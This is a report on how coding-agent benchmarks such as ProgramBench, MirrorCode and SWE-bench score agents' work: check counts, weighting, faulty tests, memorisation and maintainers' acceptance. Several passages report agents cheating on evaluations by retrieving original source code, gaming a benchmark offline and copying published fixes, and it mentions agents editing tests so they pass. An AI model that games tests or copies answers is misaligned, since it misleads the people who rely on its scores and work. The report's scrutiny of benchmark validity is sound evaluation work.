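Strict success also depends on the number of checks. If an agent has a 99% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it finishes 61% of tasks that have 50 checks and 13% of tasks that have 200. Strict success rates therefore aren't comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of checks. This matters most for benchmarks that test whole programs, such as ProgramBench and MirrorCode, because whole programs need many checks. Partial scores depend on how many checks cover each feature. If a company writes forty tests of an invoice's layout and one of its tax, a program that passes every layout test but always gets the tax wrong scores 98%.

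On hard tasks, strict success may barely distinguish one weak agent from another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 changes to real codebases, which experienced engineers had designed and selected to be difficult. Four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. Partial scores are therefore better for noticing early progress, but worse for deciding whether to use the result. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest partial score, 67.3%, but on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit on all five runs.

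These results don't show how people would do, because neither Zhang's team nor Yang's asked programmers to attempt the same tasks under the same limits. A programmer with two hours and no feedback might well fail two of the 507 hidden tests too.

### Weigh the failures, and count the hours

One remedy is to weight each check by what happens if it fails. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave every check a weight, with the weights on each task adding up to 1, and added two kinds of rule. If an artifact fails a "blocker", its score is capped, for example at 0.60. If it breaks a "gate", such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests unchanged, it scores zero.

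For the invoice program, the company might give 0.3 each to correct totals, refunds and partial deliveries, and 0.1 to layout. It might also make correct totals a blocker, so that a program with wrong totals can score at most 0.6. A program that gets only the layout wrong would then score 0.9, and one that gets only the totals wrong would score 0.6 instead of 0.7. If the agent edits the company's tests so that they pass, the score is zero.

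*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pass-or-fail result but divides the checks into those an artifact must pass and those that only inform the reader. For example, an agent that reorganises existing code fails if it leaves the old, unused version behind, but not if it forgets to update the documentation. This avoids failing good work over small things, but someone has to decide what is small, and documentation might be essential for a library that thousands of strangers use. The company should decide how much each check counts before any agent runs, or it may be tempted to adjust the weights until the result looks right.

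Weighting the requirements doesn't remove the gap between the average score and the share of work that is finished. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) studied agents working on established company codebases and weighted each unmet requirement by how much it would matter to the business. The average score was about 66 out of 100, but only two or three of the 43 deliveries were complete, depending on the round of judging.

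The other remedy is to report how long a competent person would need to finish the program. Suppose two invoice programs each fail ten tests. In one, all ten fail because of a rounding rule that a programmer can correct in an hour. The other cannot record partial payments, and adding this means redesigning how it stores payments, which takes three weeks. Both programs have a partial score of 95% and a strict success score of zero, so a reader can only tell them apart by the time needed to finish them.

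The hours needed to finish the agent's program mean more when compared with the hours needed to build the whole program by hand. If building it by hand takes 200 hours and finishing the agent's version takes 20, the agent has saved 90% of the work. If finishing takes 180 hours, because the programmer first has to understand thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, the agent has saved only 10%. Finishing could even take longer than starting again. Unlike the partial score, the percentage of work saved doesn't change just because someone splits one test into five.

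Measuring the hours is expensive because it requires people who know that kind of software, and their estimates will differ. METR has made such estimates for agents' pull requests. A cheaper first step is to give the agent the list of failed tests and see whether it can finish by itself. The company would then need a second set of hidden tests, because the agent could pass the ten listed cases without fixing the underlying fault.

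## Test whether agents can finish whole programs

In spring 2026, two benchmarks tested whether agents can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 finished none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, but it finished 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode, from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the two benchmarks work.

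### ProgramBench: a program, its manual and no tests

Suppose the company has an old invoicing program but has lost the source code. Under ProgramBench's rules, an agent would get the manual and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It could enter an order, look at the resulting invoice, and try again with a refund or a foreign address. It would then have to write a new program that behaves the same way. It could choose any programming language but would have no internet access.

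In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used a separate agent to write the tests. That agent could read the original source code, and it kept adding tests to reach parts of the code that earlier tests had missed. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the result, such as the text it prints or the files it creates. The researchers threw out any test that the original program didn't pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. The median program had 770 tests. The agent rebuilding the program never sees the tests.

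That agent may take up to 1,000 steps and six hours, with no limit on cost. Its program counts as resolved if it passes every test, and as "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95%. The originals range from tools of a few hundred lines to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP programming language, and their median length is 8,635 lines.

When ProgramBench came out in early May, none of the nine models tested had fully resolved a program. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost resolved six of the 200 programs, or 3%. But it passed 51% of the tests on average, and 74% on the programs that Yang's team rated as easy.

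The score of zero lasted about a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5, which wasn't among the original nine models, had solved a first program. It did so at each of its two highest reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* identifies the program as cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. One program is only 0.5% of the benchmark, but Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) put GPT-5.5's almost-resolved rate at 13.5%, or 27 programs.

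By October, the best reported almost-resolved rate was 70.5%. We can't infer from this how many programs an agent had finished, because a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still count as almost resolved, and in May the almost-resolved and fully resolved rates were very far apart. But the rise shows that the original zero was a poor guide to how soon agents would get close to finishing programs.

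### MirrorCode: most of the tests are visible

In MirrorCode, the agent also gets the manual and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It gets about two thirds of the tests too, with a tool that runs its code against them any number of times. The remaining tests, 34% on average, are hidden, so an agent that only stored the right answers to the visible tests would fail. The output has to match the original's exactly, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the agent's program passes every test, visible and hidden.

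The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and cryptography. For Epoch AI's leaderboard, agents write each of the 15 larger programs in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. An agent gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks. Each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

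Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in *MirrorCode* in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. The developers estimate that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week.

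Under MirrorCode's own rule, though, the agents didn't solve gotree. Epoch AI explains in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. It calls these versions near-perfect, which seems fair.

At the June release, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, and GPT-5.5 came second, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that the developers estimated the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The hardest tasks were still unsolved when Clark wrote in late July. These scores predate the newest models.

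Some failures may have come from a lack of budget. One of the hardest programs discussed in April was Pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Axis of Ordinary (2026), in *Links for 2026-04-12*, quotes the developers as saying that agents were still making progress on the harder tasks when they ran out of tokens, and that Claude Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt Pkl with more tokens. A later run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, so the leaderboard's seven-day limit would have cut it off.

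### Why the same model scored 0% and 56%

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 15 of the 25 |
| How the developers chose them | Open-source programs that run without the internet | Open-source programs that they judged fair to rebuild |
| What the agent gets | The program and its manual | The program, its manual and about two thirds of the tests |
| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |
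| Completion criterion | All tests | All tests |

The completion criterion is the same, so it can't explain the difference. Program size doesn't explain it either. Gotree has almost twice as many lines as the median ProgramBench program, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to resolve even the smallest ProgramBench programs.

Visible tests are probably a large part of the explanation. A MirrorCode agent can check at any time which visible tests its program still fails. A ProgramBench agent can compare its program with the original, but it has to think of the inputs itself and decide when it has tried enough of them. Seeing the tests also made a large difference in FeatureBench. Some models also did little to check their work in ProgramBench. GPT-5.4 typically issued just 17 commands per task, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

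The effect of the budget is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues argue that their limits didn't hold the agents back, because the agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Scores also correlated only weakly with the number of steps (0.27) and with spending (0.21). But an agent that stops early might well continue if it were shown what was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task and 66 times as much on gotree. The low ProgramBench spending may therefore be a result of the hidden tests, which the agent can't use to find what is still wrong.

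Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by first showing agents two thirds of ProgramBench's tests while keeping the six-hour limit, and then raising the limit as well. If most of the improvement came from showing the tests, the agents had mainly lacked feedback.

MirrorCode carefully screened out programs whose behaviour a person couldn't reasonably work out, whereas ProgramBench treats whatever the original program does as the specification. MirrorCode's 56% success rate therefore applies to programs that come with a good description of what they should do, which plenty of real software lacks.

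### The dispute over impossible tasks

Soon after ProgramBench came out, critics argued that some of its tasks were impossible. The agent that wrote the tests had read the source code, so it could test features that the rebuilding agent could not have known about.

As an extreme case, suppose the old invoicing program prints a special report when someone types an eight-letter password that the manual doesn't mention. The agent rebuilding the program can run the old one any number of times, but there are about 209 billion possible passwords. At a thousand tries per second, it would need more than six years to try them all.

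The critics' real example was seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences. They found that its hidden tests use two commands, including kfreq, that are not in the documentation the agent receives.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reported checking all 200 tasks and finding no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation. They also argued that the tasks are solvable because an agent could see the behaviour behind any test by running the original program with the same input. Thinking of that input takes thoroughness, which is one of the things they wanted to measure. In Snorkel AI's *BenchTalks #2*, John Yang added that some people had also thought SWE-bench impossible when it was released, but models later did well on it.

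The comparison with SWE-bench doesn't settle much, since a benchmark can be both very hard and partly unfair. And if the critics are right about seqtk, the check of all 200 tasks missed at least one case. The argument that every behaviour is observable is correct, but it also applies to the secret password. An agent could find kfreq by brute force. There are about 12 million five-letter strings, so trying them all at a thousand per second would take 3.3 hours, well within the limit. But finding the command this way wouldn't show much about the agent's ability to build software.

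A few unfair tests would distort the fully resolved rate. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and the unfair tests were spread at random, a program with 770 tests would have a 54% chance of containing at least one, which would make it practically impossible to resolve. The almost-resolved rate would hardly change, because it allows for far more failures than that. It is therefore the safer measure of progress on ProgramBench, though it is a weaker measure of whether agents finish programs. We can't tell how close to 100% the fully resolved rate can get until someone counts the unfair tests across the whole benchmark.

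The critics also noticed that one of the original programs fails 79 of the tests listed for it, about 10% of the total. Those tests were marked as ignored, so this is less worrying than it sounds.

It would help to know how people do on the same tasks, but Yang's team ran no human trials. They guessed that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. One programmer who attempted MirrorCode tasks by hand recalled never quite reaching 100%, even after generating large numbers of random inputs to look for differences from the original program. Most programs have bugs, and an exact copy has to include them, so the programmer sometimes had to spoil a clean design to reproduce an odd result.

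If the old invoicing program rounded some taxes incorrectly, the company would want the new one to get them right, but ProgramBench and MirrorCode would both mark the correct program as wrong. Some of what agents fail to finish on these benchmarks is therefore work that no customer would ask for.

### Did the agents remember the originals?

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, whose code the models probably saw in training. An agent that seems to have worked out how gotree behaves might partly be recalling gotree's source code. If so, it would do worse on a company's private software.

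Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't account for most of the results but may have contributed to them. The successes are more convincing evidence than the failures, which may be weak evidence because a model is more likely to have memorised a famous program, and famous programs may also be larger and harder to rebuild.

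ProgramBench provides further evidence against word-for-word copying. The rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median of 1,173 lines of code and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Yang and colleagues also had agents rebuild the programs in a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose for all three GPT models and stayed about the same for the rest. The Claude models may have scored lower because they could no longer rely on memorised code, or because the new language suited them or the task less well. An agent could also remember how a program works and write it in another language, so this experiment can't rule out memorisation.

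Press (2026), another member of the ProgramBench team, argued that models can't have memorised the answers because their first scores were close to zero. This is a good argument against perfect recall but a weaker one against partial recall, since models that fully resolved almost no programs were already passing up to half of the tests. Partial recall would especially help with something like kfreq, which an agent could know about from the source code but not from the manual.

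In a trial with internet access, a panel of AI judges found that three of the four models broke the rules on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by finding the original source code. This suggests that the models couldn't simply recite the code from memory. Yang's team blocked internet access in the main experiment to prevent this cheating, although Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the team later described agents gaming the benchmark even offline.

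### When there is no original to copy

On MirrorCode, agents finished programs that would probably take a person weeks, or came within one test of finishing them. That is strong evidence that agents can do more than the easy first part of a large project. But as with the C compiler, the agents could find out what was correct by running an existing program.

Agents don't always need an existing program to copy, since the best agent in Zero2Repo finished most of its small programs from exact written requirements. The successes on Zero2Repo and MirrorCode all started from a full specification, meaning that someone had already decided what the software should do in nearly every case.

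The company's new invoice program may have no original to check against. If a customer receives half an order and returns it, the refund could include half of the delivery charge, all of it or none. The agent can't find out which is right by running more tests. Somebody at the company has to decide, and may not realise this until a customer complains. An agent could help by noticing the gap and asking, but neither ProgramBench nor MirrorCode measures whether it would, because the original program's behaviour already settles every such question.

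MirrorCode's tasks may be unusual in other ways too. METR helped develop MirrorCode partly to get longer tasks for measuring how much agents can do. But in a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone involved in the work wrote that MirrorCode's tasks turned out to be less representative of those METR already used.

A benchmark could test whether agents can find out what a specification leaves out. Its developers could write a full specification, remove some of the decisions from the agent's copy, and let the agent question someone who knows the answers. The hidden tests would cover the removed decisions. If agents finished nearly as many programs as they do with the full specification, MirrorCode's results would be a good guide to new software as well. If they finished far fewer, those results would apply mainly to programs that someone has already specified in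 full.

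## Check the tests themselves: wrong solutions accepted, right ones rejected

A benchmark score depends on the tests as well as the agent. If the invoice company's tests only include orders for a single item, a program can pass them and still get every longer order wrong. This is a false pass, a wrong solution that the tests accept, and it makes the agent look better than it is. If a test looks for the word "Total" and the program prints "Amount due", which would suit the company just as well, the test rejects a correct solution. This is a false failure, and it makes the agent look worse than it is. Researchers have checked for these errors most thoroughly in SWE-bench and the benchmarks that followed it.

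### How SWE-bench grades a change

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that someone posted about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before a human programmer resolved the issue. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark uses two groups of tests to check whether an agent's patch is correct. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch regressions. The agent doesn't see any of these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

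Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix. As a result, wrong fixes can pass and correct ones can fail.

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that creating the point (1, 2) crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was off. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch by the agent CodeStory that skips the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation is off. The patch fixes the crash and passes the tests, but SymPy then also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. The human programmer repaired the check instead of skipping it.

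OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a false failure. Users wanted Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to show the type of each variable. The human programmer put part of the solution in a new function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name, even though the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem correctly but names its function something else will fail before the tests check any diagrams.

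### How often wrong patches pass

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three agents. They first ran each project's full set of tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. They then had a language model write tests to compare how the agents' patches and the human ones behaved, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

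A difference isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the disputed behaviour. They estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which would have raised the agents' scores by about six points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as right. If all of them were wrong, about 31% of the passing patches would be wrong.

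Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure with tougher tests. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth.

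New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests. Even without counting rejections on those 53 tasks, the tests rejected 15.2% of the patches.

Some of the other rejections are debatable. In one task, agents had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The new tests rejected 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text, because a password stored as a number would then cause an error. That is a real fault, but Yu's team's summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so this test is open to much the same objection as the one for get_annotation.

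The measured rate also depends heavily on how hard someone looks for faults. Yu, Zhu and colleagues' earlier *UTBoost* (2025) also used a language model to add tests to SWE-bench, but its tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%.

### How often right patches fail

The original SWE-bench had many unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. That figure is probably too high, since a task was flagged if even one of its three reviewers saw a serious problem. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new version, up from 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the flawed tasks had made agents look less capable than they were.

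Some flawed tasks remained. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pyreverse task. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the issue didn't ask for.

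The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The audit also provides almost no evidence about false passes, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 tended to fail. If weak tests had accepted o3's wrong patches, the task would have looked solved and stayed out of the audit. So we can't use the audit to determine whether scores were too low overall.

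This helps explain why scores had stopped rising quickly. If all 82 tasks were impossible, an agent couldn't score above 83.6% without luck or prior knowledge of the fixes, and the best score was already 80.9%.

### SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a similarly built benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

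Most of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered such tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher considered them the main problem in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had cleared. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average. But at least one agent had passed each of those tasks, so the drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller.

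Models can sometimes pass a broken task. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound and another 9.4% mainly had weak tests. A model that passed all of these and no others would score 75.3%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements from nearby code or by remembering the human fix.

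Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked the tests in both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random from each, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

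DeepSWE's tests may well be better. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original, and each has a handwritten check of what the software does, not how the agent wrote it. But Datacurve was grading its own product, and the language model it used as judge could also be wrong. Thirty tasks is also a small sample, since one unfair test can fail all 30 runs on its task.

### Solutions that models already know

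As with ProgramBench and MirrorCode, models may have seen the answers to SWE-bench in training, a problem known as contamination. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. In one case, Gemini returned the changed line of code and its line number when given only the task's ID.

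The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire a contaminated benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's own model was one of the three models, and the examples it published are hard to explain without memorisation. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorised, so we can't tell from the examples how much memorisation adds to a score.

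Memorisation can also help a model pass an unfair test, as it might with the kfreq command in ProgramBench. One Django task requires a new edit_only option, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Agents sometimes find the published fix while working on a task. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after catching some models copying solutions.

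Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used footnotes to their own scores to acknowledge signs of memorisation. OpenAI hasn't published which tasks it judged broken in either audit, so outsiders can't exclude those tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, along with a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

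### Correct the score for both errors

If we know how often the tests make each kind of error, we can estimate how many solutions were really right. Let t be the true share of right solutions, a the share of wrong solutions that pass, and b the share of right solutions that fail. The observed score r is then

r = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

and solving for t gives

t = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose an agent scores 60% on tests that accept 20% of wrong solutions (a) and reject 4% of right ones (b). Its true rate is 0.40 / 0.76, or about 53%. On 1,000 tasks, it would have about 526 right solutions and 474 wrong ones. About 505 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones would pass, for a total of 600.

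The next table keeps b at 4% and varies a.

| Wrong solutions that pass (a) | True rate if the score is 60% | True rate if the score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 58.1% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 52.6% | 92.1% |
| 30% | 45.5% | 90.9% |
| 40% | 35.7% | 89.3% |

If we know only that the tests accept between 10% and 40% of wrong solutions, an agent that scores 60% could have a true success rate anywhere from 36% to 58%. At a score of 90%, this uncertainty hardly matters, because the agent produces few wrong solutions that could pass.

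Yu and colleagues' 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, so it can't be used in the formula for a, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. For their leading agent, 62.2% of tasks had a patch that passed the stronger tests, and another 16.6% had a wrong patch that passed only the original tests. If the tests never rejected a right patch, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, and a was 16.6 / 37.8, or 44%. Using 20% for a would give a true rate of 73.5% instead of 62.2%.

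The formula assumes that every solution is clearly right or wrong, but Wang and colleagues couldn't classify two thirds of the patches they examined by hand. It also assumes that error rates measured on some agents and tasks apply to others. They may not, since a stronger agent's mistakes are probably subtler and more likely to pass. With Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro, the best score of 80.3% would correspond to a true rate of 106%, so at least one of those rates must be wrong for that model on the full set of tasks. The formula also doesn't correct for contamination, because a memorised fix is still a right solution.

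If a is the share of wrong solutions the tests accept and b is the share of right ones they reject, the two errors cancel out when the score equals a / (a + b). Scores below that point are too high, and scores above it are too low. With a = 20% and b = 4%, the point is 83%, so most scores would overstate what the agent can do. With Datacurve's rates, the point is only 26%, and a SWE-Bench Pro score of 60% would mean a true rate of about 76%.

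It isn't clear whether the top scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high or too low. Suppose its tests reject 16.4% of correct patches, in line with OpenAI's count of flawed tasks. The leading agent scored 78.8%, which falls to 62.2% without the passing patches that Yu and colleagues judged wrong. If they are right about those patches, the agent's true rate was 62.2 / 0.836, or about 74%. If only 11% of its passing patches were wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' estimate, the true rate was about 84%.

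Test errors also affect how fast agents seem to improve. If a and b stay the same, the score rises by only (1 − a − b) times the true improvement, so with a = 20% and b = 4%, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.6 points. But if newer models have memorised more of the fixes, their scores can rise even when they are no better at solving new problems.

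## Ask whether the maintainers would accept it

Even perfect tests check only what a program does. Suppose an agent adds partial refunds to the invoice program and copies the tax calculation into a new file. Every refund is correct, so the tests pass. But a maintainer would probably send the pull request back, because whoever next changes a tax rate will have to remember to change it in two places. To find out how often this happens, we can show maintainers changes that passed the tests and ask whether they would merge them.

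### Eighteen issues, and nothing ready to merge

In August 2025, METR ran a small initial study using 18 real issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests from the human pull requests, and it passed those tests 38% of the time.

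METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests themselves and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, including one that didn't implement the main function correctly. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read. The 11 pull requests that failed the tests had the same problems with documentation, formatting and missing tests about as often, so the test results were little help in predicting these problems.

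None of the 15 changes was mergeable as written, but the repairs METR thought necessary were smaller than that result suggests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing changes mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for an average issue. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they are probably too low because whoever made them could look at the finished human solution.

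Four passing changes are also a very small sample. Even if maintainers would merge half of all passing changes, there would be a 6% chance that they would reject all four. Hypothesis and stdlib have strict standards, and many smaller projects would accept code without full documentation.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR's second study, from March 2026, used real maintainers and many more changes. METR recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

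The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have disagreed with earlier reviewers mainly about the finishing touches.

METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of the human result, which is 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%.

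This is the same correction as the one for faulty tests, with the maintainers in place of the tests. It assumes they reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, the true share of good changes would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.32), or 41%. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

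After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. It appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that had failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid change had failed the tests. OpenAI's audits found unfair tests more common, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

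### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. A change that doesn't solve the issue is a false pass, so METR's gap overlaps with the wrong patches that Yu and colleagues found with stronger tests. Correcting a SWE-bench score for both will subtract some failures twice.

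The reasons for rejection also show progress that the acceptance rate doesn't. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes had failed the tests, while more of Claude Opus 4's worked and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

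METR found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing, but five models are too few to settle the question. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

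### One attempt and no feedback

Human programmers usually revise a pull request after reviewers comment on it, and the 47 human changes had already been merged once. The agents had one attempt and received no comments. METR acknowledges that this isn't an equal comparison, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. It suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to produce a finished change. An easier experiment would be to give each maintainer's comments to the agent once and ask for a second review. If most of the gap disappeared, an agent's rejected change would mainly need one extra round of review.

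Better prompting might help even without feedback. METR thinks it likely that better instructions could fix many of the remaining quality problems, and in its first study it mentions giving the agent good examples from the project. It is hard to fault an agent for breaking a convention it had no reason to look for, although a new human contributor would normally check how the existing code does things.

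The review also lacked continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that projects run on every pull request. METR couldn't run them because it had restored each project to an old version. In normal use, an agent could see a failed style check and fix the problem before anybody read the code. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests, and they reviewed the human changes without these checks too, so the adjustment should account for part of the problem. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. That favoured the agents, since missing tests were the most common fault among the passing changes in its first study.

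The most serious limitation now is that the models are old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the tests on about two thirds of the 95 issues. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports scores of up to 89.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so METR's figure of one half may not hold for current agents.

### Newer models and stricter graders

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), from the data company Snorkel AI, measures something similar on newer models. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, based on pull requests from February 2026 or later, mostly by experienced contributors. The instructions are short and vague, like a message from a colleague. A second agent checks new features by reading the submitted code and adapting an expert's test plan to it, which avoids rejecting good solutions over a name, as the tests for Pyreverse could.

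A "basic solve" passes all the tests, while a "tasteful solve" must also meet standards for code quality, such as following the project's conventions and not adding needless code. Two language models compare the code's quality with that of the human solution. The pass mark is low, equivalent to anything above a D on a scale from A to F.

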